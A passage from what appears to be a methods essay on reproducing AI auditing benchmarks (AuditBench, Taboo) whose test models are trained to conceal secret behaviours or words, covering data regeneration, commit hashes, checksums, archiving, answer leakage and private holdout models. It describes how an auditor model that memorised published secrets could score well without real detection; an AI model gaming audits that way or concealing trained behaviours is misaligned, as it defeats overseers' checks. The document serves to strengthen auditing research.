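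AuditBench similarly depends on Goodfire for its sparse autoencoders and for the written explanations of their features that its agent reads. If the licence permits, a release should include every explanation the auditor saw, because new explanations of the same features could change the score.

Regenerating AuditBench's data is harder still, because the demonstrations come from a "helpful-only" version of Claude Sonnet, a model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Companies generally restrict access to such models, and Sheshadri and colleagues do not give the model's version number or explain how outsiders could get access.

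The same helpful-only Claude generated the concealment data for all 56 models, including those that learned their behaviour from documents, so most outsiders probably can't regenerate the full training data for any model in the benchmark. They can regenerate the documents for as long as the ordinary commercial models that wrote them remain available. Replacing the helpful-only model with another would test a different training recipe.

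The released training data matters more because it lets anyone with enough computing power run a seed replication, even if nobody outside Anthropic can produce new conversations in the same way.

### Keeping the same files available

Owners can change or delete their Hugging Face repositories at any time. For example, the history of *llama_70b_synth_docs_only_increasing_pep* at one point had six changes, and its weights, configuration and chat template were about a month newer than its description. Two groups who downloaded it by name a month apart may therefore have tested different weights.

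The label on the newer weights, "Upload model", does not explain the change. The faulty KTO data can't be the reason, because this model had no concealment training.

Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, which records every change as a commit. Each commit has a hash, a string of characters calculated from the files and the earlier history, so any alteration produces a different hash. Downloading a model by name fetches the newest version unless the user specifies an exact version by its commit hash. A paper should therefore give the hash for the adapter, the base model and each dataset.

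A checksum identifies the exact contents of a file. The usual kind, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different result. If the checksum in a paper matches that of a downloaded file, the file is the one the researchers used, even if it came from another site. Comparing checksums also detects tampering at the host, if the published checksum is stored elsewhere.

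Researchers need a second copy of each file in an archive such as Zenodo, because a hash or checksum can't restore a deleted file. Zenodo gives each deposit a permanent identifier and doesn't let authors silently replace its files. The Taboo adapters are easy to store, at about 0.2 GB per model if every linear layer has a rank-16 adapter. AuditBench's 84 Llama adapters would take roughly 280 GB, or about 3.3 GB each, so an archive might have to start with the training data and the models behind the main results.

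### When every group tests on the same models

Public weights let several groups compare their methods directly, but their results are not independent. *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b* uses AuditBench's weights and a modified copy of its evaluation code. This is a sensible way to test a new method, but if its results agree with the original paper's, the agreement could come from a peculiarity of the 70-billion-parameter models or an error in the shared code. Further papers on the same weights, like further trials on one model, cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from training.

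The groups also learn from each other's results. If one paper finds that a certain layer works well, the next may start from it, and after several papers the community has tuned its methods on the scored models. This can happen even if each group follows its own validation procedure correctly.

### When the secrets become known

Publication can also compromise later tests. The model names and descriptions on Hugging Face often state the secret word, and language-model developers collect training text from the web, so a future auditor model may already have been trained on the benchmark's answers.

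AuditBench is particularly vulnerable to memorization. An agent that had memorized its 14 behaviours and recognized the name PRISM-4 could guess ten of them at random and include the right one 71% of the time, above the best tool's average of 58.0%. Changing the name in the prompt isn't a simple fix, because the models learned their behaviour as PRISM-4. Taboo has the same weakness on a smaller scale, since an agent that knew its three words could pick one at random and be right a third of the time.

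The auditors in the original experiments were released before these benchmarks, so they are unlikely to have learned the answers in training, but a newer model that replaces a retired auditor might have. A simple control is to have the new auditor guess the secrets without access to the test model. If it guesses correctly more often than an older model does, its later scores need correcting, or the benchmark needs new secrets.

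Researchers can also put a unique string in their data files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. This works only if developers choose to filter for the string.

### Whether to hold some models back

One answer to both problems is to release most of the models and keep some private as a final test. Developers of a new method would tune it on the public models, fix every setting, and submit it for a single evaluation on the private ones. Private models with the same secrets but new seeds would show whether the method depends on particular weights. Private models with new secrets would also test whether it depends on known answers.

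If the test models are kept private, outsiders can't check that the models learned and hid their secrets, and they have to trust whoever runs the test. White-box methods need access to the activations, so the holder must either run other people's code or share the weights under an agreement. Every result returned also reveals a little about the private models, and the benchmark stops working if its holder loses interest.

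The holder can reduce the need for trust by publishing a checksum of each private model when the benchmark opens. When the holder later releases the weights, anyone can confirm that nobody swapped them. But a plain checksum of a secret word would reveal it, because anyone could compute the checksums of 1,000 common nouns and find the match. Adding a long random string to the word before computing the checksum prevents this.

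For Taboo, full release seems better. Training a model takes minutes to a couple of hours, so developers can freeze their method and then train test models with new words and seeds. They should fix the number of new models beforehand and report the results for all of them.

The case for private models is stronger for AuditBench, because training on a 70-billion-parameter base is expensive and outsiders can't regenerate all of its data. A few new behaviours, each with at least two runs, would be a useful private set. The holder could release the set after a fixed period and replace it with another.

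### A release checklist

A release should include every training run, even those that failed a check or crashed, so that others can test whether the rule for excluding runs affected the result. If storage is short, the release should at least include each failed run's scores, logs and reason for exclusion.

| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Runs | Every seed, with weights, training log and check scores; failed and excluded runs, with reasons |
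| Index | A table that links each published score to a file, commit hash and checksum |
| Base model | Exact version and precision, chat template and system prompt |
| Adapters | One from each training stage, with instructions for combining them |
| Training data | The exact files, including unrelated chat, and their order if a script fixed it |
| Training | Script, full configuration, library versions and hardware; what the seed controlled; which text counted toward the loss |
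| Data generation | Prompts, dated model versions, filters and known faults; any model that outsiders can't use |
| Elicitation | All settings, how the researchers chose them, and on which models |
| Auditors and judges | Dated versions, prompts and saved ratings |
| Raw outputs | Every reply, readout and guess, including those from the untuned base model |
| Private models | How many exist, who holds them, their checksums and when they will become public |
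| Licences and archive | A licence for each adapter, dataset and script; the base model's terms; a second copy with a permanent identifier |
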